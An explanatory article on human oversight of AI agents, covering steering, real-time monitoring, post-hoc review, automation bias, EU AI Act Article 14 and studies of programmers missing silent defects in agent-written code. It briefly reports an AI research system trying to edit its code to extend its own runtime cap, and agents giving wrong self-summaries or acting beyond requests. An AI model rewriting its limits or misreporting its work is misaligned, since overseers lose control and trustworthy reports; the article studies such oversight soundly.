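# Human oversight and real-time correction of AI-assisted team work

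## What overseeing AI-assisted work involves

Human oversight of AI means supervising an AI system to catch and correct its failures. It has become an everyday concern for teams that use AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal using tools such as code, files or a browser. An agent's mistake may change a file or send a payment before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until somebody uses it.

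For example, an analyst at an electricity supplier has to refund customers after a billing mistake. She gives an agent the goal and steers it before it starts by telling it which tables to read and blocking its access to the live billing database. The agent then writes and runs the code that works out each refund. She can watch it run, and it sometimes stops at an approval prompt, a request that she must accept before it takes its next action. Afterwards, a colleague looks at the resulting file, and perhaps also at the trace, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and intermediate results. The colleague signs off the file, and the payment system sends it to the bank at five o'clock.

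Suppose the code counts some two-meter households twice, but nothing crashes and the total looks about right. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the available checks and gives no outward sign of failure. If the colleague replaces the agent's figures with his own, that is an override. If the agent's figures were sound and his are worse, it is a false correction. If the agent instead passes the two-meter households to a person, because it is uncertain or because the analyst set that as a condition, that is escalation. The goal can also change. If the company changes its refund policy at noon, an agent that follows its written instructions exactly will produce the wrong file. The growing gap between the written goal and what the team now wants is usually called drift.

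### Before, during and after the run

Experts define the scope of oversight differently. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines it as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) also include work done before and after the run, because a person who uses an agent hands over discretion as well as action. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into steps, and it can make a mistake at either stage. The analyst never told the agent how to treat a household with two meters, so it decided for her.

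Steering covers whatever people decide before the agent starts. They configure which folders and services the agent may reach, how much computing time it may use, and which actions need approval. They also guide the agent, for example by revising the plan with it, supplying context or breaking a large task into small ones. Steering can prevent a failure entirely, but only if someone foresaw it. If an analyst gives too little guidance, the agent fills the gaps with its own assumptions, but explaining a method in too much detail can take her nearly as much work as coding it herself.

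A limit may also fail if the agent can rewrite it. Passi and Singh cite tests of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research from the idea to the written paper. Its developers had capped the running time of each experiment. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the cap instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

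Real-time monitoring means watching the work while it runs, with the ability to pause, redirect or stop it. Agent products already offer plan previews, live plan panes and scrolling logs for this. Passi and Singh think many of these displays start from what is easy to show. A log of tool calls, for example, does little to help a person notice that the agent has just kept a false item from a tool's output. They want builders to identify the few cues that reveal a failure while someone can still act on it. In the refund case, a running count of payments per household would be more useful than the whole log. Approval prompts stop the agent, but the person who must answer often cannot easily reconstruct how it reached the interim result.

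Post-hoc review, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing, takes place after the agent has finished. It is the most familiar of the three practices and can be the shallowest, since a reviewer who checks only the output learns nothing about the procedure behind it. But reading the procedure is slow. In one study they cite, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to name two cities. Passi and Singh advise against relying on the agent's own summary of what it did, because such summaries can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

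### What the overseer needs

Being present at the right moment is not enough. Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight, which they draw from earlier scholarship and from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory:

- Knowledge: the person understands what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls do.
- Observation: the person can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output.
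- Control: the person can direct the work, for instance by restricting data access or forbidding a course of action.
- Timely intervention: the person can step in to pause, redirect, revise, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

The last condition depends on the other three. The colleague who signs off the refunds has a working reject button, but he will press it only if he knows that agents mishandle duplicate records, can see how this one treated them, and has the standing to hold up a payment run. In the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did, and partly because the market rewards agents that finish tasks without interruption.

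Other expert groups have arrived at similar lists. Langer and colleagues name epistemic access (the overseer can find out what matters about the situation), causal power (the overseer can change the outcome), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two concern the overseer's own state and have no direct counterpart in Passi and Singh's list of four. A reviewer with every tool he needs may still be exhausted or more interested in finishing than in checking the work. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee on AI in military command, a human-AI team's success depends on whether people can predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and exert control in time. The overlap between the lists is reassuring, but they are based on reasoning, and none of the three works measured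 whether teams that meet the conditions catch more errors than teams that do not.

A person who must approve work without the means to judge it becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone in a better position to take the blame for a failure than to prevent it. Passi and Singh therefore assign much of the responsibility to those who build agents and decide what users can see, and to the organisations that deploy them and decide whether reviewers have time to check the work.

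### The timing condition

The intervention window is the time between an error and the point at which its harm can no longer be undone. A correction prevents the harm only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < intervention window*

All the clocks start at the error, so the time to notice includes every minute in which nobody is looking.

Here is the refund case with invented numbers. The faulty code runs at 14:00 and the file goes to the bank at 17:00, which leaves a window of 180 minutes. The colleague opens the file at 15:30 and spots a doubled refund at 15:50, 110 minutes after the code ran. He needs 45 minutes to find the rule that causes the doubling, and 20 more to correct the code, rerun it and approve the new file. The total is 175 minutes, so the new file is ready five minutes before the deadline. If he had opened the file half an hour later, the total would have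 been 205 minutes, and the faulty file would have gone to the bank 25 minutes before the new one was ready.

Of the 175 minutes, 90 passed before anybody looked. A sharper reviewer or a better trace would have shortened the remaining 85, but a check at 14:30 would have saved an hour without requiring more skill. The late reviewer can also act before he has a diagnosis if he is able to put a hold on the payment run. If placing the hold takes two minutes and he notices the doubled refund at 16:20, the hold is in place at 16:22 and the diagnosis can wait until morning. A hold requires less understanding than a repair, because the reviewer needs to know only that something is wrong. It also gives him more time for the diagnosis and repair, provided that stopping the run does no serious harm.

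The window for intervention closes when the harm occurs, which may be well after the agent finishes. In the example, the agent finishes within minutes, but post-hoc review still arrives in time because no harm occurs until the five o'clock transfer. If the agent could pay customers directly, the window would shrink to seconds, and only a limit set beforehand or an approval prompt would help. Passi and Singh are referring to this second kind of case when they warn that detecting failures only after a run narrows or eliminates the window for effective intervention.

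Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good outcome. A fast override can be a false correction, and a silent defect may go unnoticed indefinitely, in which case the speed of everything else does not matter.

### Why people who only watch fall behind

Long before AI agents existed, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) asked why operators so often intervene late or badly when an automatic system fails. The National Academies committee summarized about 30 years of this research as showing that people have significant difficulty monitoring complex automation.

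"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the problem. It is an argument about industrial plants and cockpits, not an experiment. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. According to the National Academies summary, as automation becomes more advanced, the human contribution becomes more crucial, but the human is less likely to still have the manual skill to make it. Workload also tends to jump when the human takes over. For example, an analyst who has not written a refund calculation for two years will need more than 20 minutes to repair one.

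Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who only watch a process tend to lose it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task that an expert system partly or wholly automated. When the system failed, people who had been working with it took longer to decide what to do, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Those who had stayed involved in the decisions lost less awareness. The National Academies committee attributes the wider problem to lapses of vigilance, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the system, and the lower engagement of people who have little to do. It adds that sharing the task through intermediate levels of automation improves awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the problem. A clearer display helps only once the person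 is looking at it.

A person who is watching for errors can still miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the situation calls for. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments. Automation bias could also weaken the sign-off in the refund case, which looks like a second, independent check. The National Academies committee concluded that an AI system's accuracy directly affects the decisions of the people who use it, so they are not independent judges of its recommendations.

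Better systems are still difficult to oversee, and in one respect they are more difficult. In a 2014 review, Linda Onnasch and colleagues described a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when everything works but increases dependence, which may make performance worse when something fails. Endsley made a similar point in 2017, arguing that the more reliable automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to have the critical information and be able to take over. Passi and Singh apply this to agents, and argue that one that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent. A team therefore cannot assume it will keep catching the same share of errors as its agent improves, though this does not make an unreliable agent the better choice, since it produces more errors to catch.

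Much of the evidence comes from operators of aircraft and other control systems, or from simulations of their work. The committee's forecast that the same problems would persist with more capable AI is reasonable but uncertain. Unlike a pilot, an analyst reading code can work at her own pace and scroll back.

### What European law requires

The European Union has made oversight a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the official text, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

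- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

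Most of Passi and Singh's conditions have a counterpart in Article 14. The counterpart for timing is weak, because the article requires that oversight be possible during use but sets no standard for how quickly an overseer must be able to notice or act. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer at the seminar that Langer and colleagues report, explained that the provider must determine suitable oversight measures, and the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and border control.

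The duty does not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July and took effect three days later. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The refund agent probably belongs to neither group.

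The rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before they take effect only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may limit how far Article 14 applies to Annex I products where other EU product law already gives equal or better protection. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

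The amending regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The standards matter a good deal for Article 14 because much of its meaning depends on the word "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough as an open challenge, and predicts that compliance tests will be complex to develop. An inspector can easily check a stop button, but can learn whether the person beside it would press it in time only by watching people work with a system that goes wrong.

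## Programmers looking for hidden faults in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, gave 36 programmers a coding agent, planted faults in some of its code, and recorded what each person did before handing in the work. Some faults made an automatic check fail. Others, called silent defects, passed the check, so participants had to find them unaided.

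A laboratory is a good place to study silent defects because the experimenters know where the faults are, whereas records of ordinary work leave many of them out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents but counted a failure only where the developer pushed back against it, so its figures omit defects that nobody noticed.

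### Faults that pass the tests

Programmers often check code by running tests, which feed it sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test can expose a fault only if its inputs trigger the fault. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Agents had to rewrite the code that hands a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The project's own test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five of the agents' solutions did not convert other passwords to text. All 25 passed the test, although each would fail on a password stored as a number.

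Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 solutions from 30 leading agents of the time. All of the solutions had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. When they ran stronger tests, 2,184 of the solutions failed, about one in five. They used language models to write the new tests, so a few of the rejections may be mistaken. To reduce this risk, they confirmed that the accepted human solution still passed, and they loosened tests that were too strict about how a solution worked.

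Human reviewers reject even more. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that agents had written by late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged). The maintainers also rejected working code for poor style, so not all of these rejections reflect silent defects. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on how much freedom to give coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 13 of them named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

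### How the experiment worked

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they looked closely only after something had visibly gone wrong. One recalled that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore used the experiment to test whether people examine an agent's work closely when nothing prompts them to, and whether the extra care after a visible failure carries over to the next task.

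The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each participant's screen had a code editor, a panel for talking to the agent, an area for running the code on inputs of their own, and a brief that listed the task's requirements. When a participant asked for the function, the agent wrote it straight into the file. The participant could then read it, edit it, run it or question the agent about it.

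Participants also had to run "pre-merge checks", whose contents they could not see, and could hand in the code only once it passed them. According to their instructions, these checks covered basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Each participant did six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently wrong for another, and wrong for the third in a way that made the checks fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues counterbalanced the conditions, varying their order across participants, because practice or tiredness could be mistaken for an effect of the silent defect if it always came last. They also counterbalanced which set of three tasks came first. Each participant kept the same order of conditions in round two, with new tasks.

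Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. Those who had submitted code with a silent defect learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

After every task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements, and how thoroughly they had evaluated the agent's suggestions. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, and software logged their typing, cursor movements, test runs and messages to the agent.

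### One task, from request to evidence

The BILLING task shows what finding a silent defect required. The participant asks the agent for a function that calculates each member's total from a list of charges. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds, and ignore cancelled charges. The silently wrong version ignores refunds too, yet it passes the pre-merge checks.

The participant now has to choose what to try. These amounts are invented, but the logic is that of the task:

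| Input for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement in the brief, but it cannot reveal this defect. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal it either. Testing a charge with an equal refund does reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. The participant still has to see that $40 is wrong, correct the refund rule and run the test again. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code and noticing that it never subtracts anything.

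Nine of the 12 people who received the faulty version of BILLING found and fixed the defect. It was the easiest of the six.

### How many defects the participants resolved

Across all six tasks, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They resolved 10 of 36 in round one and 18 of 35 in round two. The total is 71 rather than 72 because one participant did no work on the last task.

| Task | What the silent defect did | Resolved | Average confidence (1–5) | Average minutes |
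|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.67 |
| ATTENDANCE | Dropped members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.30 |
| EQUIPMENT | Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.92 |
| WAITLIST | Kept the first request in the list instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.40 |
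| TAGS | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.11 |
| BILLING | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.14 |

The rates run from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends as much on the choice of these six defects as on the people looking for them. In CONFLICTS, the fault was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than". The code merged a class that ended at ten o'clock with one that started at ten o'clock in the same room. It gave the right result for classes that clearly overlapped or were clearly apart, so only a test in which one class started exactly when another ended would show the error.

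BILLING may have been easier because the brief mentions refunds and a reader can look for the matching line of code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is false. Ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions written by a language model, and they tended to do better where they could match each clause of the assertion to a clause of the description.

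The improvement in round two is harder to interpret. Participants had seen their results by then, but they had also had more practice, and no comparison group went without the feedback. Some also became suspicious of the experiment itself. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". So the 28% from round one is probably closer to what reviewers would catch if nobody had recently shown them a hidden failure.

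Programmers may review code more or less carefully in ordinary work than they did in the experiment. Half of the agent's solutions that initially passed the checks in the experiment were wrong, compared with about one in five in the collection that Yu and colleagues retested, and people may look less hard for faults when they are rarer. But one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and programmers may be more careful with code that customers will use.

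### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed each of the 71 attempts to find out why participants missed so many defects. They classified every message to the agent and every test a participant wrote, and combined these classifications with the logs. A second person independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the original classification 75% of the time, so the boundaries between stages are somewhat uncertain.

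| How the attempt ended | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant examined a plausible risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |
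| The participant fixed the defect after a targeted evaluation | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect without one | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. When participants did produce evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases and fixed it in 26 of those 30. The main difficulty was deciding what to test. Reminding people to check the code would probably have helped little, because in 65 of the 71 attempts they had already gone beyond the required checks.

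In interviews afterwards, one participant described copying the instructions to the agent and asking it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs that code often gets wrong. This lets the agent decide which cases matter, and the person may never learn what remains untested. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tested that requirement separately, and saw the code fail. Dissanayake and colleagues do not object to letting an agent write tests, provided the person understands what the tests cover.

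The stages also help to explain round two. Participants did extra checking in about 92% of attempts in round one and 91% in round two. But they produced evidence of the defect in 20 of 35 attempts, up from 15 of 36, and recognised the defect in 19, up from 11. They failed to recognise the evidence four times in round one and once in round two. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant, but the increases in targeted evaluation and in revealing evidence could have been due to chance.

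### Feeling thorough, checking and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three dimensions of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is a person's own view of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the work. The two ratings after each task measured it.
- Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see the person do to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, returning to the brief or running a new test.
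- Effective oversight is whether the person actually found and fixed the defect.

Participants can check the code and feel confident in it but still miss the fault. Someone who reruns the supplied BILLING example three times and feels sure of the result has done some checking and scores well on confidence, but the members still do not get their refunds.

Confidence was a poor guide to success, so a manager will learn very little by asking programmers whether they are sure. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. They were only slightly more confident when they resolved the defect, averaging 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones in round one, and 4.22 and 3.94 in round two. Seeing their results did not make them much more cautious, as their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

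Kaufman and colleagues found the same problem in a larger experiment with 86 Python programmers, each of whom judged ten assertions. The programmers accepted 74% of the sound assertions but rejected only 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They may have been too ready to accept what the model wrote, a form of automation bias, or it may simply be harder to find a flaw than to confirm that a statement is sound.

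Kaufman and colleagues also found that plain-language explanations did not help, even when they were accurate. Explanations that omitted part of what the assertion required led to less accurate answers than exact explanations did, and raised people's confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. A team that asks its agent to explain the code may therefore become more confident without catching more errors.

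In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of people who write scientific code, respondents' confidence in their own checking had no reliable connection with the kind of checking they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone.

The thoroughness rating was more useful, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. Comparing ratings between people revealed little, because some people give higher ratings than others. Participants also rated themselves after the task, so catching the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

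#### What the recordings showed

Time was one of the clearest signs of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect, but finding an error also seems to take extra time. Participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to repair, yet they took longer when they spotted a faulty assertion (123 seconds) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds). With sound assertions, right and wrong answers took about equally long.

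This does not mean that setting a minimum review time would produce good results. Participants spent less time on BILLING than on any other task and caught the most defects there. They spent two and a half minutes longer on CONFLICTS, and only one of the 12 caught the defect.

Participants also spent more of their time not typing on the tasks they resolved (62%) than on those they missed (43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about which cases could go wrong, but the logs don't show whether they were. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. Software that measures reviewers' diligence by their activity could therefore give low scores to those who are thinking hard.

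The glasses and the watch were less useful. When Dissanayake and colleagues pooled all the tasks, people who resolved defects moved their eyes less often, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when they compared each person's successes with their own failures. Heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish success from failure, or correct code from faulty code.

In this study, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to this rate.

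Kaufman and colleagues, with more than twice as many participants, found no evidence that programming experience, knowledge of Python or use of language models predicted accuracy. The results may differ because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to devise a test and repair a function, which takes more programming skill than judging a single assertion. Chance may also have contributed, since that study compared only six beginners with seven advanced programmers and the result was only just statistically significant (p = .041).

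### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Overall, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate whether the defect came before the failed check in a round (14 of 36, or 39%) or after it (14 of 35, or 40%). The interviews had suggested that an obvious mistake makes people more alert, in which case participants should have caught more silent defects after the failed check.

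Dissanayake and colleagues then split the cases after the failure by how soon the silent defect followed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects that were in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful, and that a single success restored their trust. They think the overall comparison hid this effect because it combined a high rate with a low one.

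The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are very small. The 11 cases came from six people. By a standard calculation, a result of 12 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 71%, and 1 out of 11 with a rate from 0.2% to 41%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats two tasks by the same person as independent. Dissanayake and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing participants instead of tasks. The difference was just significant (p = .046) and remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. However, if the six people had caught one more fault, the result would have been 2 out of 11, and a simple comparison of the tasks would give a p-value of about .14, well short of significance.

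The published counts also disagree by one. Twelve and one make 13 defects resolved after a visible failure, but the overall rate of 40% implies 14. The paper's task-level p-value of .023 fits 13 out of 24 better than 12 out of 24. An error of one matters in a study this small, because a change of the same size would make the result non-significant in the other group.

Small studies are also prone to what statisticians call the winner's curse. Only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a small study, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two groups of 33 people and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The study has only a 13% chance of detecting the difference, and when it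 does, its estimate is on average about three times the true size. The 41-percentage-point gap between 50% and 9% is probably too large for the same reason, even if there is a real effect.

The low rate also fits the explanation less well than it first appears. If people had merely returned to their usual level of care after a correct task, they should have caught about 39% of the defects, as others did before the visible failure, but they caught 9%. Either one success made these six people much less careful than they were at the start, or they were unlucky or unusually weak at these tasks. The increase from 39% to 50% on the next task is small enough to be chance.

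Even the 39% baseline may be affected by earlier visible failures, because every participant went through the same order of conditions twice. Half of the silent defects that came "before" a visible failure were in round two, after the participant had already seen a visible failure in round one. The before-and-after comparison therefore cannot rule out a lasting effect from that first failure.

Some independent evidence suggests that alertness fades quickly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car and let them watch YouTube. In one condition the car twice swerved towards the next lane for about 20 seconds early in the drive. Eye-tracking data from 19 drivers showed that they watched the road more when the car failed but soon went back to the video. By the end of the drive they were watching the road about as much as at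 the start. Their trust also recovered, but more slowly.

But going back to the video may have been more reasonable than going back to light checking, because a driver can see when a car has stopped swerving, while a programmer cannot see whether the next piece of code has a hidden fault. Dissanayake and colleagues describe their result as suggestive and call for larger studies that vary the timing of the warning independently and follow people for longer, as they become familiar with an agent.

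## Software developers supervising agents in daily work

The programmers in the experiment had one short function to check against a written brief. At work, developers decide for themselves how much of an agent's output to read, and often nobody tells them what they missed. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise their agents.

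The three researchers and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft. Developers at other firms were hesitant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The 12 Microsoft participants were on separate teams and shared no projects, but the sample still leans towards one well-funded company, where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered. Of the 17 participants, 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day.

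Dhanorkar interviewed each participant by video for about an hour in July and August 2025 and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The researchers acknowledge that their division of the work into stages partly reflects those questions. They did not watch anyone at work, so they had only the developers' own accounts.

### Work before and after the run

Much of the supervision took place before the agent started. The developers steered their agents in two ways, which the researchers call a priori control and co-planning.

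A priori control means standing limits and instructions that apply to every task. Some participants kept a list of things the agent must never delete, or barred it from using certain code libraries. One maintained a file of basic instructions about the project and considered it the team's most important asset. Others kept the default settings, and one could not choose the settings because another team had installed the agent. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did. The researchers attributed this partly to a habit of relying on one-off prompts instead of standing instructions.

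In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan for a specific task. The developer questions and corrects the plan, and divides the work into pieces that can be tested separately. If the agent keeps misunderstanding the task, the developer may write the central part of the code and leave the rest to the agent. One participant learned to plan this way after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different decision elsewhere.

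The hard part is knowing how much to explain to the agent. One participant gave the example of a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write that exact route into the code, when the program needs a setting for how long to stop. An experienced colleague would probably see this without being told.

Participants talked most about post-hoc review. How strictly they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One, whose code became part of a larger system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues relied on this person's knowledge of the code when they made decisions. Another participant was happy to leave the choices to the agent for a quick demonstration.

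Reviewing an agent's code was slow because the developers had not written it. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Asking the agent to fix a mistake also added to the reviewing, because the agent might change other parts of the code too.

### Why few developers watched their agents

Most participants never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. A few glanced at the log to check whether the agent's actions matched its explanations.

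Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that this was workable because the tasks were small, which fits the timing condition. A small task ends quickly and changes few files, so the developer can usually review the result and discard it before anyone else depends on it. Watching live would catch a mistake only a minute or two sooner, which matters little unless the agent can do lasting harm before it finishes, such as deleting shared files.

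Watching the agent also had limited value. One participant said that the agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Another found that giving the right context to an agent that had gone astray did not correct it, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. When participants noticed trouble during a run, they often relied on a rough sign such as an unusually long running time. One had learned to expect the agent to begin doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour.

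The researchers warn that quick glances are not enough for longer or more complex tasks, and their participants said little about how they would supervise an agent that ran for hours.

### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that the developers used to keep up with the volume of code:

| Shortcut | What the developer does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the plan | Checks the agent's plan instead of the code | The agent departs from its plan |
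| Trusting the tests | Reads the test results instead of the code | The tests do not cover the fault |
| Skimming | Glances at function names, explanations or a summary of changes | The fault is in a detail, or the summary is wrong |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accepts code in a language or library they do not know | They cannot tell good code from bad |

Silent defects get past the second shortcut. One participant argued that if people reviewed the tests carefully enough, they would never need to look at the code. That may be true, but the hard work would then be choosing the tests, which was the main difficulty for the programmers in the experiment.

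The shortcuts are also less independent than they look. If an agent misinterprets a requirement, it may repeat the error in its plan, tests and summary, and a developer who checks all three will find them consistent. One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when their answers matched, but this helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

The fourth shortcut is the hardest to avoid. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Reading every line offers much less protection when the reader does not know the language.

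Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. Their interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut lets through, so managers cannot use the findings to decide which shortcuts to allow.

### What usage records show

Usage records cover far more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI model, Claude. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and others from agents that its customers built. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify it.

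They measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which fits the small tasks in the interviews. But the longest turns were growing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat.

People with more experience approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750 sessions. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

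Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rising interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", which seems to contradict the interviews.

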